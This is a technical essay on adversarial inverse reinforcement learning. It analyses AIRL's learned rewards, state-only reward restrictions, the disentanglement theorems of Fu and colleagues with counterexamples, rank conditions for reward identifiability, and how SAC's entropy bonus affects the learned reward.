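log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The training signal contains the learner's own policy, but this is harmless because the term −log π(a|s) is the usual entropy bonus. The learner therefore does ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as the reward. After training, one keeps f and drops −log π, because a new learner's entropy bonus is computed from its own policy.

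During training, an ideal AIRL discriminator and an ideal GAIL discriminator using the log-odds give the learner exactly the same reward. AIRL, however, can split that reward into a part to keep and a part to discard. Someone who saved the whole signal by mistake would have GAIL's log-odds again, with all their problems. The single-step version also trained much better than the trajectory version. AIRL reached 1238.6 on the ant, and Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between AIRL and GAIL across four imitation tasks.

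In the example with one state and two actions, the expert plays A with probability 0.8. The ideal f is log 0.8 = −0.223 for A and log 0.2 = −1.609 for B, whichever learner we use to compute it. For the learner that played A 95% of the time, GAIL's reward was higher for B (1.386) than for A (−0.172). AIRL trains that learner on the same two numbers, but the f it keeps is still higher for A.

A new policy trained on f with an entropy bonus of temperature 1 plays A 80% of the time, as the expert does. Without the bonus, it always plays A. At a temperature of 0.1, it plays B about one time in a million, because dividing f by 0.1 raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power. The frozen f therefore reproduces the expert's behavior only at the right temperature. Fu and colleagues list an entropy weight of 1.0 for their point-mass maze and 0.1 for three of their locomotion tasks, so a published f needs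 to come with its temperature.

### What f contains before the learner matches the expert

Fu and colleagues derive the value of f at the end of training, when the learner matches the expert. The ideal discriminator then outputs 1/2, so exp f must equal π_E(a|s). This makes f the expert's log-probability, which is also its advantage if the expert is entropy-regularised. Their derivation does not determine f earlier in training.

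A short calculation, which goes beyond theirs, answers this. Suppose nothing restricts f and the discriminator is ideal for the current learner. Its odds, exp f/π, must then equal ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a). Splitting each occupancy into its state and action parts, as for GAIL's log-odds, gives

f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log [ρ_E(s) π_E(a|s)] − log [ρ_π(s) π(a|s)]

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)).

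In AIRL, the learner's action probabilities cancel out of the reward, but the reward still depends on the learner's state occupancy. This dependence disappears only once the learner visits each state as often as the expert does. The example with one state does not show this dependence, because every learner spends all its time in that state.

Ni and colleagues had already noticed the dependence. In an appendix, they solve the same equation for f and conclude that f is "a function of current policy", although their formula omits the logarithm and does not separate actions from states. Barde and colleagues make a similar point about their own algorithm, saying that its single-step version in effect assumes the learner and the expert have equal state occupancies, which is wrong until the learner has recovered the expert's policy.

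The junction shows how much the leftover term can matter. Turning left earns log 0.73 and turning right earns log 0.27. The bridge and tunnel states each have only one action, whose log-probability is 0, so f there is the log-ratio of the occupancies. The totals for each trip, for three different learners, are as follows.

| Learner when f was frozen | Total f, bridge trip | Total f, tunnel trip | New policy with entropy bonus |
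|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 50% | 0.07 | −1.93 | Bridge 88% |
| Bridge 95% | −0.58 | 0.37 | Bridge 28% |
| Bridge 73% | −0.31 | −1.31 | Bridge 73% |

Against the first learner, f counts the expert's preference for the bridge twice, once at the turn and once on the road. Against the learner that overshot, the term for the tunnel is so large that a new policy mostly takes the tunnel. This is the same reversal that GAIL produced with two actions, but it now occurs in the states instead of the actions. The trajectory discriminator doesn't have this problem, since it gives the bottom row's values, up to a constant, for all three learners. Switching to single steps gave AIRL a usable training signal but made its learned reward depend partly on the learner's policy again.

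The state term also explains a disagreement about what AIRL optimises. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) argues that AIRL minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(ρ_π/ρ_E) over the learner's behaviour. Ni and colleagues reply that this requires an ideal discriminator at every step, and that f would then change with the learner. Both points follow from the formula. With an ideal discriminator, the learner's signal is log(ρ_E/ρ_π), and maximising its average minimises that divergence, but f then cannot also be a fixed reward throughout training.

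Ni and colleagues' second criticism concerns AIRL's importance weights, which correct for sampling from the wrong distribution. Maximum-entropy IRL needs averages over the policy that is optimal for the current reward. To estimate these, AIRL's derivation replaces that policy's occupancy with exp f(s,a) times the learner's state occupancy. Ni and colleagues show that this substitution is exact only when the learner has matched the expert, so AIRL's updates are biased before then. Fu and colleagues' own proof similarly requires the learner to be optimal for f already.

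The same criticism applies to the trajectory discriminator, which uses its current model of the expert in place of the expert's unknown probabilities. The bias does less harm there because a sufficiently flexible reward still ends at p_θ = p_E for any learner, though the bias can change how training gets there. In the single-step version, the state term stays in f permanently if the learner stops short of matching the expert.

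### Why the last reward may not be the best one

According to the formula, f should be cleanest at the end of training. But Fu and colleagues report that rewards from the end of training are hard to optimise from scratch because they overfit to the current learner's samples. The formula describes an ideal discriminator, whereas a real one, like GAIL's, stops receiving examples of a beginner's mistakes as the learner improves.

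To reduce the problem, they also train the discriminator on behaviour from the previous 20 iterations. This can disturb the cancellation. If the formula for D still contains only the current learner's probability, f gains an extra term, log π(a|s) minus the log-probability of the action under the mixture of learners. In the two-action example, suppose the current learner plays A 80% of the time and the mixture plays it 75% of the time. The ideal f then trains a new policy to play A 84% of the time instead of the correct 80%. Using the mixture's probability in the formula instead would fix this. Guided cost learning does the equivalent by averaging, in its importance weights, the densities of all the controllers that supplied samples.

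*Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) reuses a reward from an earlier iteration instead of the final one. An earlier discriminator was trained on bad behaviour more recently, but its f also contains more of the learner's state occupancy. How early to stop therefore has to be determined empirically, with the retraining test.

### Keeping the ratio out of the reward

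f-IRL, the method that Ni and colleagues propose, uses a discriminator without turning its output into the reward. (The f in its name refers to a family of distances between distributions and has nothing to do with AIRL's f.) The reward is a separate network, r_θ(s), which depends on the state alone. For each candidate reward there is an optimal entropy-regularised policy, and this policy has a state occupancy ρ_θ(s). f-IRL adjusts θ to bring ρ_θ closer to the expert's state occupancy, so it doesn't need to see the expert's actions.

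To make that adjustment, one has to know how the occupancy responds to the reward. Raising the reward in one state makes every trajectory through that state more likely, and so also raises the occupancy of the other states on those trajectories. Ni and colleagues worked this out exactly. Up to a constant factor, the gradient of the distance is

covariance of Σ_t h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_θ(s_t)) and Σ_t ∇r_θ(s_t)

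over trajectories of the policy that is optimal for r_θ. The function h depends on the chosen distance. It is −u for the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, 1 − log u for the reverse one and −log(1 + u) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where u is the ratio. In each case h falls as u rises. A step that reduces the distance therefore raises the reward of states on trajectories where the policy goes too rarely.

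Take the junction again, with rewards of 0 for both roads and h(u) = −u. The policy takes each road half the time, so the ratio is 1.46 on the bridge and 0.54 on the tunnel. The covariance for the bridge reward is

0.5 × (−1.46) − (−1) × 0.5 = −0.23.

The update goes against the gradient, so it raises the bridge reward in proportion to 0.23 and lowers the tunnel reward by the same amount. Maximum-entropy IRL takes the same steps from this starting point. When the occupancies match, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so the first sum is the same for every trajectory and the covariance is 0. The updates then stop, and the reward keeps the values it has reached.

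The exact method depends only on the policy that r_θ determines, but in practice Ni and colleagues do not train a policy to convergence for every candidate reward. They train the previous policy for 10 more episodes with soft actor-critic (SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old data), and then take one reward step in the main benchmarks. They also compute the covariance over an equal mixture of the expert's and the policy's trajectories, because the exact gradient was not very informative when the two were far apart. They acknowledge that this mixture biases the gradient until the policy matches the expert, which is much the same defect they find in AIRL.

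### What it means to recover a reward

Ni and colleagues say that a method recovers a reward if a policy trained on it from scratch matches the expert. Once the learner has matched the expert, GAIL's ideal reward is the same for every state and action, so it fails this test. AIRL's unrestricted f passes at the same point, given the entropy bonus, but it does so by storing the expert's policy. Fu and colleagues also use a stronger sense of recovery, finding the true reward up to a constant, and for that they make the learned reward depend only on the state.

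To test their own sense of the term directly, Ni and colleagues learned rewards from a single expert trajectory, trained new SAC policies on them, and scored those policies by the true reward. The table gives the scores as fractions of the expert's return, next to the scores of the policies trained alongside the rewards. The f-IRL figures are averages over its three distances.

| Task | Maximum-entropy IRL, co-trained | Maximum-entropy IRL, retrained | f-IRL, co-trained | f-IRL, retrained |
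|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The new policies did about as well as the old ones, and better on Ant, so these rewards work without the policies they were learned with. The experts were themselves SAC policies trained on the true reward, so their return is a fair standard. Maximum-entropy IRL did nearly as well as f-IRL. Both methods use the comparison with the learner only to update the reward, and this seems to matter more than the choice of distance.

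The same experiment provides much weaker evidence about AIRL. Its reward scored −0.03 on HalfCheetah, and Ni and colleagues didn't retrain on the other tasks because AIRL's own policies had failed there. They had rebuilt AIRL with SAC, and even on HalfCheetah the policy trained alongside the reward reached only 19% of the expert's return, so the −0.03 comes from a training run that never worked. Fu and colleagues' version, which used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and 50 demonstrations, had matched its expert on that task. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends learning AIRL's reward with another algorithm, PPO, and using SAC only to train on the finished reward.

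Ni and colleagues also tested transfer to the ant with two disabled legs. New policies scored 141.1 with f-IRL's reward and 145.5 with the maximum-entropy method's reward. They took the other scores from Fu and colleagues, who reported 130.3 for AIRL with a state-only reward and 315.5 for the true reward. (They also list −29.9 for GAIL, but that is Fu and colleagues' score for the point-mass maze. The ant score is −58.8.) The scores for the three learned rewards are too close to rank, especially as the reinforcement learning algorithms differed, and all three are less than half the true reward's score. f-IRL reached 232.5 with up to 50 demonstrations, but that is the score of its best run, and the other methods' scores were not updated for the comparison.

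Their exploration experiment is a less demanding test of the learned reward. An agent starts in one corner of a square room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a tiny region in the opposite corner, or 0.1 for reaching either of two nearer corners. SAC alone always ended up at one of the nearer corners. Ni and colleagues learned a reward from a target of even coverage of the room, and this reward rose with distance from the start. They then used it as the potential in potential shaping. The agent reached the far corner over a wider range of settings than it did with GAIL's reward. Since shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even a wrong learned reward could not have changed the goal. The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward helps an agent find a goal that someone else has specified.

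## Rewards on states and rewards on actions

If the learner matches the expert, AIRL's unrestricted f becomes the expert's advantage, so a new policy trained on it behaves like the expert as long as the environment stays the same. If the dynamics change, the same actions can have different effects, but f still rewards them as before.

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled*, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards give the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. If the set contains only the training environment's dynamics, any reward that explains the expert's policy qualifies. The condition is hardest to meet when the set contains all possible dynamics.

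### Swapping two exits

An agent starts in a room with two exits. Action L leads to a goal room with a reward of 1, and action R leads to an empty room with a reward of 0. The starting room also has a reward of 0, and the episode ends after the second room. With γ = 1 and a temperature of 1, Q is 1 for L and 0 for R, so the soft value of the starting room is log(e + 1), or 1.313. The advantages are −0.313 and −1.313, and the expert picks L with probability 0.731.

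We can store what we learn from this expert as an advantage reward or as a state-only reward. The advantage reward gives −0.313 for L, −1.313 for R and 0 in the second room, where the agent has no choice. The state-only reward gives 1 for the goal room and 0 for the other rooms. A builder then swaps the two exits.

| Frozen reward | Probability of reaching the goal before the swap | Probability after the swap |
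|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| State-only | 0.731 | 0.731 |

A policy trained on the advantage reward still picks L with probability 0.731, although L now leads to the empty room. A policy trained on the state-only reward picks R with probability 0.731.

The general formula for the advantage explains the failure. When the true reward depends only on the state,

A(s,a) = r(s) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s),

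so the advantage is the true reward plus potential shaping, with the expert's own value function as the potential. The average over s′ uses the old dynamics, so after the swap this reward fails for the same reason as the hand-written table for the junction did after the roadworks.

### Splitting f into a reward and a potential

Making f itself depend only on the state would not work. The ideal discriminator needs f to equal log π_E(a|s), which differs between actions in the same state. As Gleave and Toyer point out, f therefore has to depend on the action or the next state even if the true reward does not. Fu and colleagues' solution is to build f from two functions of the state:

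f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The discriminator has the same form as before, with this new f, and training adjusts g and h together. The function h is meant to absorb the shaping, and only g is used as the reward after training.

With deterministic dynamics, setting g = r and h = V makes f equal to the advantage. In the example, h is 1.313 for the starting room, 1 for the goal room and 0 for the empty room. For action L, f is 0 + 1 − 1.313 = −0.313, as required. In the goal room, f is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

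This assumes the learner has matched the expert. Until then, an ideal unrestricted f also contains log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)), the log-ratio of the state occupancies. That term depends only on the state, so g can include it even when restricted to states. With deterministic dynamics, g = r + log(ρ_E/ρ_π) and h = V fit the ideal discriminator exactly.

Suppose we freeze g when the learner picks L 95% of the time. The log-ratio is −0.262 in the goal room and 1.683 in the empty room, so g is 0.738 for the goal room and 1.683 for the empty room. A new policy trained on this reward reaches the goal only 28% of the time, both before and after the swap. Restricting g to states stops it from storing the expert's actions, but g still depends on the learner's current policy until the learner visits each state as often as the expert does.

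### Two theorems about state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues support the restriction with two theorems. In Theorem 5.1, they assume that the true reward depends only on the state, that the dynamics satisfy a condition called decomposability, and that IRL finds a state-only reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. They conclude that this learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant, so it is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. Conversely, by Theorem 5.2, a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only.

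The proof of Theorem 5.2 uses a repeated version of the swapped exits. From state S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. An alternative reward of 1 for taking a and −1 for taking b produces the same behaviour. If the two actions swap destinations, an agent trained on the alternative keeps taking a, which now leads to B, and receives a true reward of −1 each time.

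This argument works for rewards that depend on the state and the action. But Fu and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that may also depend on the next state, and in that more general case it is false. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is not state-only, yet its potentials cancel under any dynamics, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed. AIRL's full f is an example. After the swap, R leads to the goal room, so f for R is 0 + 1 − 1.313 = −0.313, and a new policy correctly prefers R. Shaping causes problems when the reward assigns the next room's potential to an action. If a program computes the potential from the room the agent enters, it can keep h during retraining without changing which policy is optimal.

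*Decomposability* holds if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

To see why links matter, take a deterministic environment and let k = h − V be the error in the learned potential. For f to equal the advantage on every transition, we need

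g(s) − r(s) = k(s) − γk(s′).

The left side does not depend on s′, so k must be the same for every state that can follow s. If links connect all the states, k is the same everywhere, and g differs from r only by a constant.

The room example does not satisfy decomposability, because nothing leads to the starting room and so nothing links it to the other rooms. We could add 5 to its reward and subtract 5 from the rewards of both second rooms, and every trip would have the same return as before. The altered reward would still work if the exits were swapped, since the goal room would still be worth 1 more than the empty one. But if a new environment let the agent wait in the starting room, it would earn 5 for every step it waited. Fu and colleagues suggest self-transitions, which let the agent stay where it is, as one way to satisfy the condition in an environment where every state can reach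 every other. If an expert could have waited but rarely did, that is evidence that waiting is not worth 5.

### Experiments with changed dynamics

Fu and colleagues first tested the idea in small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward of 1 for acting in one state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, while AIRL with a state-action reward recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on each learned reward. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, but those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

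They also tried two continuous control tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. A wall forces it to pass on the left during reward learning and on the right during the test. In the second, the ant learns to run forwards on four legs, and the test disables the front two. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
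|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Trajectory discriminator, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The two AIRL rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in whether the reward term can depend on the action. In the maze, the state-action reward encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked, while the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. With the state-only reward, the ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. No other learned reward made the ant move forwards at all, but the state-only reward still fell well short of the true one.

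The trajectory discriminator failed with both kinds of reward. It had already failed to imitate the expert on the ordinary ant, so a state-only reward does not help if the training that produces it fails. Fu and colleagues also used a linear function for AIRL's reward term and a neural network for h. A linear function can represent less shaping than a network, which may have helped the reward transfer.

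Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a policy trained alongside a state-only reward scored 891.9, compared with 1839.8 with a state-action reward and 1811.2 for the expert. The loss was smaller on the ordinary ant (1089.3 against 1238.6) and very small on Swimmer (136.4 against 139.1).

### Where Theorem 5.1 fails

Theorem 5.1 also covers random dynamics, where it fails in an environment with just two states and two actions. In both states, each action leads to either state with probability 1/2. Each state can lead to both, so decomposability holds.

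The agent's actions here don't affect its next state. Both actions therefore have the same Q-value under any state-only reward, and the expert picks each half the time. A reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second explains this behaviour perfectly, and so does the reverse. In a new environment where the agent can choose its next state, these two rewards give opposite preferences. IRL can therefore find a state-only reward that explains the expert in a decomposable environment but is not disentangled.

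The mistake is in one step of the proof. Fu and colleagues correctly show that any two state-only rewards that explain the same policy satisfy

r′(s) − r(s) = γ E[k(s′)] − k(s)

for every action, where k is a function of the state. The left side does not depend on the action, so the *expected* potential of the next state must be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues conclude that all the states that can follow s have the same potential. That is right if each action leads to a single state, but with random transitions only the averages have to agree.

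In the two-state case, let r be (1, 0) and r′ be (0, 1). The potential k = (1, −1) satisfies the equation because its average over next states is 0 after either action. Decomposability links the two states, but the equation does not require them to have the same potential.

AIRL has a different problem here. Its f contains the potential of the next state that occurred, not an average over possible next states. The expert picks each action half the time, so the ideal f is log(1/2) on every transition. Both states can follow either state, so h must be the same in both, and then g must be too. AIRL therefore recovers the same reward for both states, whatever the true reward was. That reward fits the expert's behavior perfectly but provides no guidance once actions start to matter.

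In most random environments, the split form of f cannot match the expert's log-probabilities exactly, because γh(s′) varies with the next state and the log-probability of an action does not. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Their separate theorem that AIRL recovers the true reward, Theorem C.1, assumes deterministic dynamics, so the two-state case does not contradict it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists four restrictions on AIRL's recovery result: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, sufficient connections and coverage among the states, and training that reaches the exact saddle point. Gleave and Toyer add that AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching the optimum that the theorem assumes.

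### Comparing what the actions do

We can repair Theorem 5.1 by using the condition on averages directly. Write T(s′|s,a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and compare each action with some reference action a₀. A potential k can hide in a state-only reward if

Σ_{s′} [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)] k(s′) = 0

for every state and action. Cao and colleagues proved that the expert's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only solutions for k. This assumes that the true reward is state-only and that the expert is entropy-regularised. In the two-state case, the difference between the actions is zero, so every k is a solution and the policy reveals nothing about the reward.

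Cao and colleagues say that Fu and colleagues do not state the role of the actions precisely, and that decomposability is insufficient on some interpretations. Their counterexample is an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. All the states are linked, but the expert has no choices to make and so reveals no preferences. Cao and colleagues also show that decomposability is the right test if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Transition probabilities drawn separately at random for each action would almost always pass the general test, which may be why AIRL did well in the 16-state environments.

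Passing the test does not make the reward easy to learn. Suppose that, in the two-state environment, one action now leads to the first state with probability 0.6 and the other still does so with probability 0.5. The only solutions for k are then constants, so the policy determines the reward. With a reward of 1 in the first state, 0 in the second and γ = 0.9, the log-odds between the actions are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the expert picks the first action 52.2% of the time. Estimating the difference in rewards with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 49,000 observed choices. Cao and colleagues note more generally that a reward is harder to recover reliably when the equations are poorly conditioned, meaning that a small error in the data can change the solution a lot.

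No such test can fix an unrestricted state-action reward learned in one environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves in a general setting that potential shaping remains possible for these rewards.

### The rank condition

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces decomposability with a different condition,

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

Here |S| is the number of states, I is the identity matrix, and P contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy, averaged over the actions the policy takes. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for identifying the reward up to a constant.

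In the two-state case, every entry of P is 1/2. The rows of P − I are (−1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2), so P − I has rank 1, which is |S| − 1. The condition holds, but the policy does not identify the reward.

The proof starts from the same equation as Theorem 5.1 and averages it over the policy's actions, which gives (γP − I)k = b, where b = r′ − r is the difference between the two rewards. Zhang and colleagues then set b to zero, let γ approach 1, and find that k must be constant. But they still need to prove that b is constant. In the two-state case, k = (1, −1) and b = (−1, 1) satisfy the averaged equation for every γ.

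Averaging over actions also discards the comparison between them, which can identify the reward. Suppose that in the two-state case, one action always leads to the first state and the other always leads to the second. If the expert still picks each action half the time, we can infer that the two states have equal rewards. P is the same as before, with 1/2 everywhere, but the policy now identifies the reward. So no condition on P alone can be both necessary and sufficient for identifying the reward.

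*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes an argument against decomposability that has the same problem. In its three-state environment, the first and third states lead only to themselves, and the second leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3. All the states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, so the paper concludes that AIRL cannot recover a disentangled reward. That conclusion depends on what the actions in the second state do. If three separate actions lead to the three states and the expert picks them equally often, its indifference shows that all the states have the same reward, and Cao and colleagues' condition holds. If every action leads to each state with probability 1/3, the expert's choices reveal nothing about the reward.

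The rank of P − I equals |S| − 1 exactly when the agent following the policy eventually settles into the same group of states, wherever it starts. The three-state example fails this condition because the agent can get stuck in either of two groups.

### Random transition matrices

The dynamics are usually unknown, so nobody can check the rank condition directly. Zhang and colleagues ask how likely it is to hold. They treat P as random, drawing each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every set of next-state probabilities equally likely. They study the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

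They prove that as the number of states |S| grows, one singular value is zero and the others differ from 1 by at most order |S|^(−1/4). Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states showed this pattern. It also held when they set some transition probabilities to zero to represent obstacles, although wider barriers moved the singular values further from 1. They conclude that the condition holds with high probability in large environments, and that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL rather than AIRL's design.

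The conclusion about rewards does not follow from the result about the matrix, though that result may well be right. In the two-state case, the singular values of P − I are exactly 0 and 1, which matches the pattern the paper finds, but the expert reveals nothing about the reward. The values near 1 come mainly from subtracting the identity matrix. With many states and rows drawn this way, each entry of P is only about 1/|S|, so P − I is close to a large version of the two-state case.

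How well the policy determines the reward depends on the difference between the matrices for two actions. If we draw both matrices from Zhang and colleagues' distribution with 900 states, the largest singular value of that difference is only about 0.09, by a standard estimate for random matrices. The policy still determines a state-only reward in principle, but the evidence is weak, as in the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The distribution also describes most control tasks poorly, because it lets the agent jump from any state to any other in one step, while a walking robot or an agent in a maze can move only to nearby states.

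### When actions have costs

All of these results assume that the true reward depends only on the state. Many real goals include limiting effort, fuel use or wear, which depend on the action. To test a state-only reward on such a goal, suppose that the exit to the goal room has a heavy door, and that action L reduces the reward by 1.5 wherever it leads. The return is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for L and 0 for R, so the expert picks L with probability 0.378.

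A state-only reward can fit this behaviour perfectly by making the goal room worth 0.5 less than the empty room. The exits then swap as before, but the penalty stays with action L.

| Reward | Probability of reaching the goal before the swap | Probability after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.378 | 0.924 |
| State-only reward | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Advantage | 0.378 | 0.622 |

The state-only reward assigns the penalty for reaching the goal to the goal itself, so the new policy avoids the goal even when reaching it carries no penalty. The advantage reward does better only because the low reward it gives L happens to suit the new layout. If the true reward depends on the action, a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must also depend on it. For example, when every action leads to the same state, the true reward still favours the action with the smaller penalty, but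 a state-only reward cannot distinguish between them.

In this example, the demonstrations give no warning that the state-only assumption is wrong. Larger environments often do. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can explain a policy only if some value function v satisfies

log π_E(a|s) − log π_E(a₀|s) = γ Σ_{s′} [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)] v(s′)

for every state and action (at a temperature of 1). There is one unknown for each state but an equation for each state and action, so most policies fail the test.

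Suppose the expert sometimes starts from a second room, where L leads to the empty room and R to the goal. The choices in the first room imply that the goal is worth 0.5 less than the empty room, and the choices in the second imply that it is worth 2.5 more. No state-only reward fits both. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution in such cases, which makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible. Here it correctly gives the goal a value 1 higher than the empty room's, and leaves a penalty of 1.5 for L in both rooms. The result is exact because the penalty lowers the goal's apparent value in the first room by the same amount as it raises it in the second.

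Action costs may also explain some of the lost imitation score on Half-Cheetah. The standard version of that task subtracts a penalty for large actions, and a state-only reward cannot represent this penalty directly. Fu and colleagues do not explain the gap, and some of it may instead come from the state-only reward being harder to train with. To separate the two explanations, one could add the known penalty to the learned state reward and measure how much of the lost score returns.

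## Whether the learner's training algorithm leaves a trace

AIRL can use any reinforcement learning algorithm to train the learner, and Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). A later dispute concerns proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO improves the policy in small steps, using behaviour that the current policy has just produced. SAC reuses stored behaviour from earlier policies and adds an entropy bonus, scaled by a temperature α, to whatever reward it receives. If switching between PPO and SAC changes the reward that AIRL learns from the same demonstrations, that reward depends on the training algorithm.

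*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* claims that using SAC also makes the learned reward depend on a policy. In its experiments, AIRL imitates the expert faster with SAC than with PPO, but new policies trained on the reward learned with SAC do poorly in changed environments. The paper explains this with a theorem in which the reward learned with SAC contains the logarithm of the imitated policy, while the reward learned with PPO does not.

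### Deriving the extra term

Let r be the true reward, which depends only on the state, and r′ the learned one. The expert's policy is π*, and the learner has matched it. The theorem assumes that the expert maximises plain return, with no entropy bonus, so the expert's Q-function satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation:

Q_r(s,a) = r(s) + γ E[Q_r(s′,a′)]

Here a′ is the action that π* picks in s′. Now subtract a function of the state, k(s), from both sides, and add and subtract γE[k(s′)] on the right:

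Q_r(s,a) − k(s) = r(s) + γ E[k(s′)] − k(s) + γ E[Q_r(s′,a′) − k(s′)]

Both rewards lead to the same policy, and the proof takes this to mean that their Q-functions differ only by a function of the state, so Q_r′ = Q_r − k. Substituting gives

Q_r′(s,a) = r(s) + γ E[k(s′)] − k(s) + γ E[Q_r′(s′,a′)].

But SAC trained the learner, so the proof also requires Q_r′ to satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

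Q_r′(s,a) = r′(s) + γ E[Q_r′(s′,a′) − α log π*(a′|s′)]

The two right-hand sides must be equal. Cancelling what they share leaves

r′(s) = r(s) + γ E[k(s′)] − k(s) + γα E[log π*(a′|s′)].

The terms in k are potential shaping, which the paper handles separately through its rank condition. The last term is the alleged trace of the policy. It disappears when α is 0, the value the paper uses for PPO.

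The average of log π* is the negative of the policy's entropy, so the extra term is −γα times the entropy expected in the next state. SAC adds a bonus for acting randomly, and this term in the learned reward cancels it.

The only policy in this term is the learner's final one, which is assumed to be the expert's. So even if the theorem holds, it shows that the reward depends on the expert's policy and (through α) on the training algorithm, but not that it depends on the learner's current policy. The log-ratio of state occupancies in an unfinished AIRL reward, by contrast, changes whenever the learner does.

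### Two halls

A small example shows that the effect can occur. An agent in a lobby can leave through either of two halls, one with a single exit and the other with three. All the exits lead outside. Every reward is 0, so an expert who maximises plain return has no preference. If this expert chooses evenly among equally good actions, it uses each hall half the time.

On the true reward, a SAC learner with α = 1 would pick the three-exit hall 75% of the time, because choosing at random among the three exits earns an entropy bonus of log 3, or 1.10. For the learner to match the expert's even split, the learned reward has to make that hall worth 1.10 less than the other.

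If the owner then closes two of the three exits, the bonus disappears but the penalty stays. A new SAC learner picks that hall 25% of the time, whereas under the true reward it would pick each hall equally often. The learned reward is therefore not disentangled, as the theorem predicts.

The error comes from modeling the expert as valuing randomness when the expert does not. Maximum-entropy IRL would produce the same error without SAC.

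### Whether the premises fit together

Unlike this theorem, Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues has no extra term. Fu and colleagues use the soft Bellman equation for both the true and the learned reward, although *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says they use the ordinary one and attributes the missing term to that. If the expert and the learner have the same temperature, the entropy terms on the two sides are identical and cancel, so r′ equals r plus shaping, with no term left over from the policy.

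When the temperatures differ, repeating the derivation seems to leave a smaller policy term, multiplied by the difference between them. But the Q-functions then no longer differ only by a function of the state. If the expert's temperature is α_E, the same policy satisfies

log π*(a|s) = [Q_r(s,a) − V_r(s)]/α_E = [Q_r′(s,a) − V_r′(s)]/α.

So Q_r′ is α/α_E times Q_r, plus a function of the state, and the learned reward is

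r′ = (α/α_E) r + shaping.

A temperature mismatch between two entropy-regularised agents therefore changes the scale of the reward but adds no policy term. In the room with two exits, for example, the expert has a temperature of 1 and the goal room is worth 1. A learner with a temperature of 0.5 would infer from the same behaviour that the goal is worth 0.5. A new learner trained on that reward reaches the goal 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 62% at a temperature of 1, and swapping the exits changes neither figure.

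The remaining premise is that equal policies imply Q-functions that differ only by a function of the state. Fu and colleagues state this for entropy-regularised agents, whose action probabilities show how much better one action is than another. If an agent always takes the best action, its choices show only which action is best. It would make the same choice with Q-values of 1 and 0 as with 5 and 0, although the gap is five times larger in the second case. Zhang and colleagues, in a later paper that shares two authors with *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless assert the premise for agents of this kind.

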